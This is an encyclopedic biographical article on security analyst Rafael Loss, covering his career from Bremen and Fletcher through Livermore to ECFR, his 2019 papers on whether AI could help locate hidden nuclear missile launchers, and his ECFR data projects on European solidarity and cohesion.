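# Rafael Loss: career and work from Livermore nuclear research to ECFR Berlin

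## Education and career, from Bremen to Berlin

Rafael Loss is a German analyst of security and defence policy who writes mainly on nuclear strategy, arms control and European military affairs. He studied at the University of Bremen and at the Fletcher School near Boston, then worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the places where the United States designs its nuclear weapons. From March 2020 until 2026 he worked in Berlin for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank.

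The fullest account of Loss's moves between schools and jobs is his own, published in Tufts University's *Five-year updates*, a series in which Fletcher's admissions office asks graduates about their lives since leaving. The piece is undated but probably from 2022, since Loss mentions Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and seems to have left Fletcher in 2017. The dates and employers he gives match what his employers have published. He is the only source for his reasons for each move, and he gave them in a friendly piece for prospective applicants.

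Much of his work is about nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gain. In the simplest model, an attacker holds back if the cost of retaliation, C, multiplied by its probability, p, is larger than the gain from attacking, G. Nuclear weapons make C enormous, so much of the debate in this field is about p. That probability depends partly on whether the defender's weapons would survive a surprise attack. Nuclear states therefore want a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines or on trucks that can move and hide.

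The rest of p depends on will, which is harder to believe in when the country under attack is an ally. Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to protect its allies with its own weapons. Germany has no nuclear weapons and has been covered by the American promise since the Cold War. Retaliating on an ally's behalf could bring a nuclear strike on the protector's own cities. As Ford (2026) recalls in *A New Force Posture Concept for Europeanizing Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, Europeans therefore kept asking whether Washington would risk an American city to save a European one. Washington had its own interest in convincing them. According to ECFR's *Making defence European again* (2026), which Loss wrote with two colleagues, American nuclear deterrence has sought to reassure allies that they are safe without building their own weapons. The question has returned while NATO's nuclear posture,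 according to the Brussels think tank EPC (2025), has remained largely unchanged apart from the modernisation of the American B61 bomb and the American withdrawal from the treaty that had banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

### Bremen, the Bundestag and Fletcher

Loss took a BA in political science at Bremen, but ECFR does not give the year. His first dated positions are internships in 2014 at the German foreign office and with two members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Russia seized Crimea that year and made its first incursion into the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, while the Islamic State was taking territory in Iraq and Syria. Loss says in the Tufts University profile that both members, whom he does not name, broke with their party's line that summer. One wanted Germany to do more for Ukraine, and the other wanted more help for the Yazidis, a religious minority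 under attack in the Sinjar area of northern Iraq.

He wanted to study conflicts like these and found little on offer in security studies at German universities. The complaint is a familiar one in Germany, where peace and conflict research has a firmer place in the universities than strategic studies of the American or British kind. So he applied for a Fulbright fellowship, the American government's exchange grant, won it, and arrived at Fletcher in the autumn of 2015. Fletcher is the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University, in Medford, Massachusetts. Loss liked the breadth of its main degree, the Master of Arts in Law and Diplomacy, and the number of people there who taught security, defence and strategy. He had also considered Washington, and a scholarship from the MacJannet Foundation settled the matter in Medford's favour. (ECFR and Livermore both describe the degree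 more loosely, as a master's in international relations.)

At Fletcher he worked as a graduate assistant in the admissions office. Each semester he tried to take one course outside the usual security studies subjects, and he cites quantitative methods and gender perspectives as examples. Quantitative methods was somewhat relevant to his later work, since ECFR initially employed him to run data projects rather than to write about nuclear weapons.

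Loss turned to nuclear questions in his last semester, when he took a class on nuclear dilemmas with Francesca Giovannini. He wrote an essay for the class, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in 2017. People who work on nuclear policy read the *Bulletin*, which veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945. Loss says the essay "opened the door" to a job at Livermore, though he does not explain how. He calls the class the launching pad for his career after Fletcher.

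### Livermore

Livermore belongs to the US Department of Energy. A contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for the American warhead stockpile. Loss joined the laboratory's policy research centre, the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), which publishes studies, hosts younger researchers temporarily, and holds workshops for officials, military officers, academics and laboratory scientists.

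A weapons laboratory has practical reasons to keep such a centre. What a warhead must do depends on political questions: whom it is meant to deter and what treaty limits apply. Diplomats drafting arms control treaties also need to know what inspectors can detect. The centre's staff reflected both needs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's staff list for the centre gives its director as Brad Roberts, who had earlier run nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon. It also includes Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty with Russia, and Bruce Goodwin, a physicist who once led Livermore's weapons programme.

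Loss described the place as "extraordinarily stimulating" for its mix of technical and policy expertise. He thought he was the first Fletcher graduate to go there, and said others soon followed. The references in the 2026 brief on European defence, published after he had left, include a paper from the centre's series, the Livermore Papers.

His Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory staff page, *Rafael Loss*, lists work on arms control, nuclear strategy, extended deterrence, and how new technologies might upset the balance between nuclear powers. This last topic led to his 2019 papers on artificial intelligence and nuclear deterrence, including an article he wrote with a computer scientist.

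Sources differ on Loss's rank at the laboratory. His page on its website lists him as a research assistant but is filed under past research associates, and ECFR has always called him a research associate. A German author's note, Aufruhr Magazin's *Infos und Artikel von Rafael Loss*, uses *wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, which covers both. He may have moved up from assistant to associate, or the centre may have used the two titles loosely.

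None of these sources gives the dates of the job, but it fell between the end of his studies and March 2020, a period of less than three years.

While at Livermore, he also joined the 2019 Nuclear Scholars Initiative, a training programme run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large think tank in Washington. The initiative is part of the centre's Project on Nuclear Issues, which exists to bring new people into a field whose senior experts mostly trained during the Cold War. Each year the initiative selects a class of graduate students and young professionals, who attend workshops with officials and specialists over several months and each write a research paper. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory page lists him as a "non-resident nuclear scholar" at the project, which almost certainly refers to this programme rather than a separate appointment.

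ECFR lists two more such courses, without giving years. One was the Manfred Wörner Seminar, which the German defence ministry runs for young Germans and Americans interested in security policy. The other was a workshop for early-career nuclear strategists at the NATO Defense College in Rome.

### ECFR

Loss started at ECFR ten days before Berlin's first Covid lockdown. The city closed bars, schools and then most of public life in stages between 14 and 23 March 2020, so he started in the first two weeks of that month. He told Tufts University that he took the job partly for the chance to travel between ECFR's offices.

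ECFR is a private think tank and registered charity that began work in October 2007 and describes itself as the first pan-European think tank. Despite its name, it has no connection with the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. By mid-2026 it had offices in Berlin, London, Madrid, Paris, Rome, Sofia, Warsaw and Washington. The "council" in its name is a group of more than two hundred politicians, officials, thinkers and business people from EU member states and candidate countries, which meets in full once a year and advises the staff in between. Its chairs are Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, Lykke Friis, a former Danish minister, and Norbert Röttgen, a Christian Democrat in the Bundestag.

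ECFR's money comes from the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network that George Soros founded, and from other foundations, companies and individuals. ECFR says openly that donors pay it to advocate as well as to publish, and it advocates a "coherent, effective and values-based European foreign policy". It takes no collective positions, and each paper represents only its authors' views. Even so, Loss made his later proposals at an institution that wants Europe to act together more than it does. Single projects can also have their own backers, and the Estonian foreign ministry supported the 2026 brief on defending Europe without the United States. Estonia borders Russia and has an obvious stake in the question, so the ministry's support is relevant to readers, but it is no reason to dismiss the brief's argument.

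His first job there was as coordinator for pan-European data projects, which had little to do with nuclear weapons. He worked on the European Solidarity Tracker, a record of how Europeans helped one another during the pandemic. The *Aufruhr* note lists him as data manager in the Berlin office and project coordinator of Rethink:Europe, an ECFR programme on cooperation and cohesion among EU countries. Stiftung Mercator, the German foundation that publishes *Aufruhr*, backed the programme. The note is undated but refers to Livermore as his previous employer, so it must be from 2020 or later. It is unclear whether "data manager" and "coordinator for pan-European data projects" were successive posts or two names for one. Loss uses the second title for his work in 2020, and the duties sound much the same.

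From 2021 Loss also explained German politics to foreigners. Angela Merkel was leaving office after sixteen years as chancellor, and the September 2021 election brought in a coalition under Olaf Scholz with large plans to modernise the country. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 upset those plans, and Scholz declared a *Zeitenwende*, a "change of times", his name for a promised shift in German security policy. When journalists or diplomats asked Loss what the word meant, he wrote in the Tufts University profile, he could do little more than shrug. In the policy's first months, he saw little to show for it beyond a promise to spend enough on the depleted armed forces to meet Germany's NATO commitments, and he thought Scholz timid in supporting Ukraine.

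The invasion also led Loss to spend "more time again contemplating nuclear issues," as he put it, because Russia was making nuclear threats part of its campaign and Europeans were wondering how to respond.

His last title at ECFR was policy fellow. An older version of his ECFR staff profile, *Rafael Loss*, already includes that title. It lists his subjects as Euro-Atlantic security and defence, military operations and technology, nuclear strategy and arms control, and no longer mentions the data projects. It is uncertain when he got the title, but the firmest date for it is June 2026, from the author's note to the brief on European defence.

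On 6 May that year, ECFR listed him among its experts in the press for comments in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* on the failure to station American Tomahawk cruise missiles in Germany. The defence brief, written with Marta Prochwicz Jazowska and Jana Puglierin, the head of the Berlin office, came out in June. A second brief, *The Bear With The Bomb*, on Russian nuclear coercion, was out by 21 June, when the website Eurasia Review reposted it. In it, Loss and Westgaard (2026) argued that Europeans have few ideas, and fewer capabilities, for responding to Russian nuclear threats without firm American support.

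He left ECFR soon afterwards. The author's note from June describes him in the present tense as a policy fellow, but by 22 September 2026 his biography on ECFR's website was in the past tense. Another ECFR page lists him among its alumni. ECFR does not give his departure date or his next post, and no other reliable source found so far does either.

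## The Livermore study of AI and hidden nuclear missiles

Six months before he moved to Berlin, Loss published two papers on whether artificial intelligence could help one country find and destroy another's hidden nuclear missiles. He wrote the shorter one with Joseph Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science at Brigham Young University who had also worked at CGSR, Livermore's policy research centre. *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (Loss and Johnson, 2019) appeared on 19 September 2019 in *War on the Rocks*, an American online magazine about defence. It argued that fears of this were overstated because image recognition would not become reliable enough for the job. Eleven days later, Livermore published a twenty-page report that Loss wrote alone. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019) made the same technical case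 and applied it to North Korea. Its last part, which is gloomier than the rest and has held up better, asked how a worried government might react to such a capability even if it did not work.

Both papers grew out of a discussion already under way at the centre. On 20 and 21 September 2018, CGSR and its partner, Technology for Global Security, held a workshop on AI and nuclear deterrence. *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss, 2018) set out the background reading, and *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018) summarised the discussion. Some participants thought an AI arms race had already begun, while others considered the technology too error-prone for lethal use. They treated an actual disarming strike as premature, but raised the danger that a country might miscalculate merely because it believed an adversary was considering one.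 The likely responses included deploying more mobile launchers and keeping missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack.

### What a disarming strike requires

A counterforce attack is meant to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary can use them. A government that believes a nuclear attack is imminent may strike to limit the damage, and every weapon it destroys helps. But to escape retaliation altogether, it has to destroy or disable every weapon, because one surviving warhead could do unacceptable harm. In Loss's view, the main obstacle to such a disarming strike has always been that no attacker could be certain of finding every weapon.

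He also borrowed the idea of first-strike stability, which describes when nuclear forces tempt governments to shoot first, from Glenn Kent and David Thaler of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1989 they compared how badly each side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it struck second. First-strike stability exists when neither side's forces give it a reason to strike first. It is poor if a country could lose its whole arsenal by waiting but would suffer much less by shooting first. The measure covers only the forces themselves, while fear and misjudgement are part of the broader idea of crisis stability.

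Several nuclear states rely on mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles. The usual example of how hard they are to find is the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty, and special forces claimed another twenty or so. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey, which Loss quotes at length, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what the aircraft hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects with similar heat and radar signatures. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands jointly mapped likely launch areas, roads and hiding places. No Scuds appeared, so it is unknown how much the preparation helped.

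The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think hiding nuclear weapons has become much harder since 1991. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they pointed to better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and to faster processing of their data. They wrote that finding mobile forces was still a major challenge, but that countries could no longer assume concealment would protect their weapons.

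Loss's test case is a North Korea scenario from the journal article behind that brief. Twenty satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which makes images through cloud and at night, could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on as many as fifty passes a day. Eight drones, four inside North Korean airspace and four outside, could keep about 97 percent of the road network under constant watch. North Korea suits this kind of search because it is small and its long-range missiles are enormous. The nine-axle vehicle that carries its Hwasong-15 missile cannot leave the road in much of the country. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that their result does not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

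### Seeing a road and recognising a launcher

Loss's main objection is that Lieber and Press estimate how much of the road network the sensors can cover, then assume that the attacker will recognise any launcher on it. In practice, someone has to pick out the launcher from the lorries and tankers on the same roads before it moves again. More sensors would make this harder for human analysts by giving them more images to check. The Pentagon already had that problem with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, and in 2017 it set up Project Maven to have software review some of the footage. The difficulty of recognising launchers led to the hope, or fear, that AI would be able to do it.

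An attacker would need very reliable detection to find every hidden launcher, as the following illustration, which is not from Loss's papers, shows. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and an attacker finds each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is then *p*²⁰, which is about 54 percent if *p* is 0.97 and about 82 percent if *p* is 0.99. (The 0.97 here is a detection rate, not coverage of 97 percent of the roads.) To be 95 percent sure of finding them all, the attacker would need a *p* of about 0.997, and would still have to hit every one. Real errors would not be independent. A disguise that escapes detection once will probably do so again, so an attacker who misses one launcher may well miss several.

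### The technical arguments

Loss and Johnson begin with the training data. An image-recognition program learns from labelled pictures, and there are many pictures of lorries but few of any particular launcher. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, a program that calls everything a lorry will be right 99.9 percent of the time. Training can therefore produce a program that scores well but misses launchers. Adding artificial pictures of launchers would help but cause false alarms, because some lorries would look like the artificial launchers.

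Engineers can reduce the problem by penalising a missed launcher more heavily than a false alarm. The shortage of pictures also matters less than it did in 2019, since a model can now learn general visual patterns from unlabelled images and then adapt to a new task with fewer labelled ones. DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in August 2025, includes a version trained on 493 million satellite images. It is unclear whether such a model could reliably find North Korean launchers, and any government that knows has good reason to keep the answer secret.

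Loss and Johnson also argued that a picture shows what a vehicle looks like, while an attacker needs to know what it does. People can often infer this from visible details, but Loss and Johnson thought AI was much worse at it. They also wrote that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples or carry knowledge easily from one field to another. That was a fair description of the image classifiers of 2019, but not of the leading general-purpose models of 2026, which combine images with text and can often explain what an unfamiliar object is for. The argument still holds for a launcher that looks exactly like a commercial lorry, though a human analyst would have the same problem.

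Sharper images bring a problem that computer scientists call the curse of dimensionality. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers, and doubling the resolution in each direction makes that 40,000. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially, so any collection of examples covers a shrinking share of them. Loss cites an article on this by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. But Domingos also explains there that the problem is partly offset because real examples cluster in a small part of the space of possibilities. Pictures of vehicles, for example, have much in common, and modern networks routinely exploit this.

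Loss and Johnson also rely on two results from machine-learning theory. One is the bias-variance trade-off. For a standard measure of error,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error from a model too simple to capture the real pattern, and variance is the error from a model so sensitive to its training examples that it also fits their random quirks. Noise is error that no model can remove, even with more data. If a launcher and a lorry produce the same radar image, for example, no program can tell them apart from that image. Loss and Johnson say that reducing bias generally increases variance, and vice versa. The equation still holds, but the trade-off is less strict than they suggest. More data can reduce variance without adding bias, and Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that very large models can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new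 data.

The other result, by David Wolpert, is that no algorithm outperforms all others on every possible problem. This is the weakest of their arguments, because an attacker only needs an algorithm that is good at finding launchers on a particular country's roads.

Loss and Johnson's best-known illustration, the travelling salesman problem, has the same weakness. The salesman wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. By their count, ten cities give 3,628,800 possible routes, and sixty give more than there are atoms in the known universe. With 120 cities, they write, a supercomputer with one processor for every atom in the universe, each testing a trillion routes a second, would need longer than the age of the universe. This is true of a computer that tries every route, but exact solvers eliminate huge numbers of routes at once by proving that none can beat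 the best route so far. Martin Grötschel found the shortest tour of 120 West German cities in 1977, and a team using the Concorde program solved a case with 85,900 points in 2006. Recognising a launcher is also a different kind of problem from finding the shortest route.

Deception is a much better argument because it does not depend on any fixed limit to what AI can do. Loss suggests covering the launchers so that they no longer match the training pictures, or putting launcher-shaped shells on other vehicles as decoys. An adversary might also slip false examples into the training data. The searcher can respond with new sensors and better software, and FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as evolving together. Loss expects the balance to keep moving towards the great powers, which have more money and sensors. But an attacker still cannot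 know beforehand whether the other side has a deception it has not yet used.

The attacker also cannot run a realistic test. Peacetime exercises can show how often software spots a launcher that is behaving normally, but not how often it would spot one whose crew expects to die if found. Trying the whole system on a real enemy would risk nuclear war. Better AI can raise the detection rate in the illustration above, but it is not enough by itself for a president to know what the rate will be in a real attack.

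### Why an imperfect capability could be dangerous

Loss and Johnson accept that leaders might consider an imperfect capability good enough, especially if they trusted missile defences to stop the weapons that survived. The Livermore report adds that a country that thought an attack was imminent might strike to limit the damage, even if it didn't expect to find all the weapons. Its enemy would know this and prepare accordingly.

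Loss observes that nuclear planners tend to assume the worst. The United States keeps land-based missiles partly in case its submarines become easier to find, and China and Russia worry about future American missile defences rather than the present ones. He expects North Korea to treat AI the same way. In the simple model of deterrence, North Korea would see *p*, the probability of retaliation, falling and try to raise it.

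North Korea has poor options for protecting its missiles. Fixed silos are easy to find, and accurate weapons can now destroy them. The road network limits how much more it can use mobile launchers. Concealment is more promising, but launchers need supply vehicles and an open channel for receiving orders, and either can reveal their location. North Korea could also give field commanders authority to launch, store warheads with the missiles, and keep the force on high alert. These measures would make retaliation harder to prevent, but they would also make an accidental or mistaken launch more likely in a country that already has an incentive to fire before it loses its weapons. Loss adds that if North Korea built more missiles and American forces kept pace, China might begin to fear for its own arsenal.

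Others at Livermore had similar concerns. In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) wrote that the mere perception that a country can target hidden weapons could upset deterrence. But it is less certain that governments would respond by delegating launch authority. Long and Green, whose work Loss uses, found no evidence that even Pakistan had done so, despite strong pressures on its short-range nuclear forces. North Korea moved in this direction in September 2022 by adopting a law that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command of the nuclear forces. This fits Loss's prediction about behaviour, but the law is a response to threats against the leadership, so it is poor evidence about AI.

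Later writing has put more emphasis on speed. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an Arms Control Today review of *AI and the Bomb* by James Johnson (not Loss's co-author), describes Johnson's concern that faster systems will leave leaders less time to calm a crisis. That danger exists even if no one can find every launcher.

### The replies

The Scud hunt supports much of the case for mobile launchers, but it may be a bad guide. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) give at least five reasons. American intelligence had not studied Iraq's launch sites and hiding places in advance. Iraqi crews took orders by landline or courier, which left little for the Americans to intercept, whereas a government would probably want faster contact with its nuclear forces. A Scud weighs less than half as much as a large mobile intercontinental missile and is harder to spot. The coalition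 used conventional bombs, but an attacker with nuclear weapons could destroy a launcher without knowing exactly where it was. Finally, the stakes were different. Loss acknowledges these objections in a footnote but still gives the Scud hunt a prominent place in his argument.

Long and Green's evidence comes mostly from the Cold War, when the United States combined satellite images with intercepted communications to follow Soviet launchers and learn how they operated. This matters for Loss's conclusion because he concentrates on image recognition, and radio signals can also reveal a launcher's position. However, Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, notes how often Long and Green use words such as "likely" and "could", which is natural in writing about classified programmes. Long and Green also report that the United States wanted to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet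 mobile force, a modest target for a disarming strike.

Zachary Kallenborn, a freelance analyst who specialises in drone swarms and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, replied directly to Loss and Johnson on 10 October 2019, also in *War on the Rocks*. In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, he accepted that AI makes mistakes but objected to judging it in isolation, because spies, satellites and drones can supply better data and human analysts can check what the software finds. He argued that an attacker only needs to know where every weapon is for long enough to strike, and that in a crisis neither side would know whether this was possible.

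The point about the window is good and supports Loss's own worry about perceptions. The point about human checking is weaker. An analyst can reject a lorry that the software has wrongly flagged, but may never look at a launcher that the software has missed, and this second kind of error is what makes a disarming strike fail. Other intelligence might reveal the missed launcher, but the attacker would again have to be sure that it had.

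### The launchers in Iran

The most relevant recent evidence comes from the American and Israeli bombing of Iran in 2026. *Conventional Long-range Strike, Defense, and Strategic Effects*, a commentary from that year, calls intelligence the foundation of every aspect of Israeli and American operations in 2025 and 2026. Even so, the bombing had limited results against missiles. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a commentary on air power and mobile targets, cites a *Washington Post* report on a confidential CIA assessment that Iran still had roughly 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles after weeks of heavy bombing. President Trump had said perhaps 18 or 19 percent of Iran's missile capability remained.

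Estimates from November 2026 are similar. Lior Ben Ari (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half its prewar stock. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, officials said the exact number was difficult to track. Some of these missiles may be new, so the November figure is a poor measure of how many survived the bombing.

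The launcher figure is closer to Loss's question, but it is not a detection rate for AI. The attackers used conventional weapons, had other targets, and may have located launchers underground that they could not reach. A nuclear attack might have destroyed more launchers, but to succeed it would have had to destroy all of them. Two of the world's best-equipped air forces had weeks to search and failed to destroy about three quarters.

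## Data projects and surveys at ECFR

Loss left missile launchers behind when he moved to Berlin. The data projects he coordinated at ECFR belonged to Rethink:Europe, which Jana Puglierin directed.

At ECFR, Loss worked on an event count, an expert survey and indices, while the opinion polls were mainly other people's work. These kinds of data are easy to confuse. For the question of whether Germany stood by Italy in the spring of 2020, an event count lists what Germany sent and when. In an expert survey, officials and analysts say which governments they found helpful. An index bears on the question only indirectly, because it combines figures on trade, travel, trust and much else into a score for how closely Italy is tied to the EU. A representative opinion poll uses a sample of Italians who resemble the whole population to estimate what Italians in general think.

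### The European Solidarity Tracker

Loss and Claire Busse, the project assistant, wrote the June 2020 article that launched ECFR's *European Solidarity Tracker*. They argued that Europeans had helped one another far more than the news coverage suggested, and they disagreed with the many people who had concluded that the EU was failing its citizens. In early March, France, Germany and other countries had restricted exports of medical supplies, and governments across Europe had begun closing their borders. On 10 March, Italy's ambassador to the EU, Maurizio Massari, had publicly pleaded for quick and concrete help.

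ECFR's *European Solidarity Tracker* (2020) defined solidarity broadly. Medical solidarity meant sending supplies or staff, or treating another country's patients, and economic solidarity meant financial support. Politicians' statements and promises counted as "declared" solidarity, while private donations and cross-border citizens' initiatives counted as "people-level" solidarity. ECFR left out what governments did for their own citizens. It also left out the flights that brought stranded Europeans home, because there were so many that they would have crowded out everything else.

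ECFR names 29 associate researchers who contributed. They and the Rethink:Europe team collected items from public sources, such as ministry announcements and news reports, and checked them for accuracy and duplicates. Much of the coordinating was presumably getting so many people to apply one definition. They stopped on 30 September, after seven months, with more than 1,200 items.

One entry, for 21 March, reads: "2 French COVID-19 patients arrive for treatment in a hospital in Freiburg, Germany." ECFR recorded Germany as the giver, France as the receiver and the type as medical. This counts as one entry in the total, as does Germany's delivery of a million masks to Italy on 13 March. Luxembourg took in seven French intensive-care patients, flew six more to hospital and lent France two helicopters, all of which is also counted as one entry. Germany had closed its border with France to most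 travellers five days before the Freiburg patients arrived, but ECFR collected only acts of help, so the closure is not in the entry or the total.

In his closing article, ECFR's *Tracking European solidarity during covid-19*, Loss reported 131 acts of medical solidarity between member states, 83 of them in March and April, when deaths were highest. This count is good evidence against the claim that Europeans did nothing for each other. Loss also used the data to correct the impression that China had stepped in where Europe had not. Most Chinese deliveries were commercial sales, and donations had almost stopped by mid-May.

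But people who said the EU was failing mostly meant that help was too small or too late, and a total can't show whether they were right. The dates are more useful. In *Unity in Adversity?*, Marton (2022) went through the 336 entries for 4 March to 30 May and reprinted those he thought meaningful. The earliest help for Italy on his list is the German delivery of 13 March, three days after Massari's plea, which suggests the ambassador had a point.

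Marton, a political scientist at Corvinus University in Budapest, kept only 66 of the 336 entries. He wanted to measure help between governments, so he dropped 120 that were only declarations, along with company donations and citizens' initiatives. ECFR had included these openly, so the entries he dropped were not all errors. Some of his other objections hold however solidarity is defined. For example, Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden (the "frugal four") made a counter-proposal to the Franco-German plan for a recovery fund, hoping to limit what they would have to pay, and ECFR counted it as four acts of solidarity, one for each country.

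Duplicates are hard to avoid in this kind of work, and Marton seems to have missed one. His list has two identical entries, dated 16 and 21 April, for Estonia giving Spain 30,000 face masks and 2,000 units of disinfectant through a NATO relief centre, and these are probably the same gift.

The broad definition also affects ECFR's finding that every member state showed solidarity, which is unsurprising when politicians' statements count. In Marton's shorter list, only 18 of the 27 gave practical help to another member by the end of May.

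Loss and Puglierin were more careful about this in ECFR's *The truth about European solidarity during corona*. They wrote that it was too early for final judgements, that governments could have acted faster, and that not everything presented as solidarity deserved praise, citing Hungary's shipments of masks to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries. The data still included Hungary's deliveries to Romania, and Hungary ranked third by number of acts, behind Germany and France.

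In *Minding the Gaps*, Marton and Szent-Iványi (2025) later cleaned the data for the whole period, added four cases and were left with 80 acts of practical help between member states. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1,200 items, which include actions by EU institutions. They concluded that joint EU measures mattered far more than gifts between countries. A count of acts does not show how large each one was. One EU scheme lent governments up to €98.4 billion to support short-time work and similar measures, whereas Cyprus gave €50,000 to a hospital institute in Rome.

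### The EU Coalition Explorer

The Coalition Explorer, an expert survey, was several years old when Loss arrived. Josef Janning led the project and Christoph Klavehn managed it when ECFR published *EU Coalition Explorer* (2017). The survey for the 2020 edition opened on 11 March, within days of Loss starting work, so others had probably written the questions. He had more time to influence the analysis and presentation. Earlier editions were PDF files, while the 2020 edition was an interactive website.

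According to ECFR's *EU Coalition Explorer* (2020), the survey ran until 28 April in all 27 member states. ECFR emailed invitations to foreign ministries, parliaments, think tanks, journalists and others who worked on European policy, and asked some of them to forward the invitation. In all, 845 people answered at least the first substantive question and 684 finished the survey.

Most questions in ECFR's *EU27 Survey 2020* (2020) were about the respondent's government. Respondents named up to five countries that their government contacted most, found easiest to work with or was most disappointed by. They also picked its five highest priorities for the next five years from a list of 20 policy areas. The answers therefore show which countries have a reputation as good partners among people who follow relations between these governments professionally. ECFR's associate researchers also mapped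 what each government wanted in the same 20 areas, because two countries can be in constant contact and still want different things.

Climate policy rose from tenth to third among the priorities, a rise that Loss noted had coincided with the climate protests that began in 2018. Puglierin and Ulrike Franke used the survey for ECFR's *The big engine that might*, on what France and Germany could achieve together. For a second survey in May, *Coronavirus Special* (2020), ECFR asked 744 professionals how helpful other countries had been in the pandemic. Paweł Zerka, who wrote up the results, called Germany the undisputed crisis leader. Marton's cleaned event count also shows that Germany helped more countries than any other country did, which makes the finding more convincing than either source would alone.

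Results for single countries need more caution, because 845 respondents in 27 countries average only about 31 per country. Even in a random sample of 31, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, because people chose whether to answer and some received the invitation from colleagues, so the true uncertainty is unknown. The timing also complicates comparisons, because someone who answered on 11 March had seen much less of the pandemic than someone who answered in late April.

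### The EU Cohesion Monitor

From 2016, Janning, Klavehn and Almut Möller developed the Cohesion Monitor, an index of how ready EU countries and their citizens are to act together. Busse, Franke, Loss, Puglierin and Zerka produced the fourth edition, which was published in December 2020 and covers 2007 to 2019. According to ECFR's *EU Cohesion Monitor* (2020), the index combines 42 factors into ten indicators. Five describe "individual cohesion", meaning people's experiences, attitudes, expectations, voting and well-being. The other five describe "structural cohesion", which includes trade, EU funding, shared policies and security.

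The factors come in different units, from euros of household income to numbers of soldiers abroad. Klavehn explained in ECFR's *A blueprint for measuring European cohesion* how the team converts them to a common scale from 1 to 10. For a factor where more is better, the usual formula amounts to

score = 1 + 9 × (x − min) / (max − min),

where x is the country's figure. For something bad, such as unemployment, the top of the fraction becomes max − x. To set the minimum and maximum, the team takes the middle half of all observations and extends it at each end by one and a half times its width.

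The team sometimes overrules the formula. For turnout in European Parliament elections, the formula gave a maximum of 90.43 percent because some countries make voting compulsory, and the team lowered this to 70. If the minimum is zero, a turnout of 50 percent then scores 7.4 instead of 6.0. Lowering the maximum is defensible, but it is a judgment call, as is giving all ten indicators equal weight in the overall score.

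By this measure, cohesion in 2019 was the highest since the series began. In ECFR's *The crisis that made the European Union*, Busse, Loss, Puglierin and Zerka reported that structural cohesion had risen since 2007 in 25 of the 27 countries. Individual cohesion was only slightly higher than in 2007, and trust in the EU was still much lower. Greece, Italy and Spain had weak structural scores, mainly because of their economies. Central European countries were closely tied to the EU, but their citizens were less involved with it.

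The word "cohesion" can easily mislead, because trade and EU money can tie a country closely to the union even when its government resents the union's rules. Hungary was among the strongest countries on structural cohesion in 2019, although its government had been quarrelling with Brussels for years over the courts and the press.

The index also rests on ECFR's stated assumption that cohesion is a precondition for acting together. The pandemic was an early test, with mixed results. Although cohesion was at a record high, governments first closed borders and hoarded masks. Four months later they agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund. ECFR credits cohesion with helping Europe to recover from its bad start, which is plausible, but fear of another euro crisis could have produced the same deal.

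### Partners outside Europe

Loss later worked with Carla Hobbs, Puglierin and Zerka on *Multilateral Matchmaker*, a search for partners with largely untapped potential to help Europeans on climate, development, security, internet governance and trade. They combined an index with interviews. They began with 173 countries and dropped 30, mostly because of missing data. In each field, they gave each remaining country two scores from 0 to 10, one for how closely its positions matched European interests and one for how much it mattered to the problem.

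The final list depended on more than the scores. ECFR explains that the team removed close allies, Russia, the EU's European neighbours and members of BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, India and China. The team then consulted colleagues and looked for a balance between regions. It chose 12 promising and less obvious partners, not necessarily the 12 best. They are Mexico, Colombia and Chile in Latin America; Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Morocco in Africa; and Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates in Asia and the Middle East.

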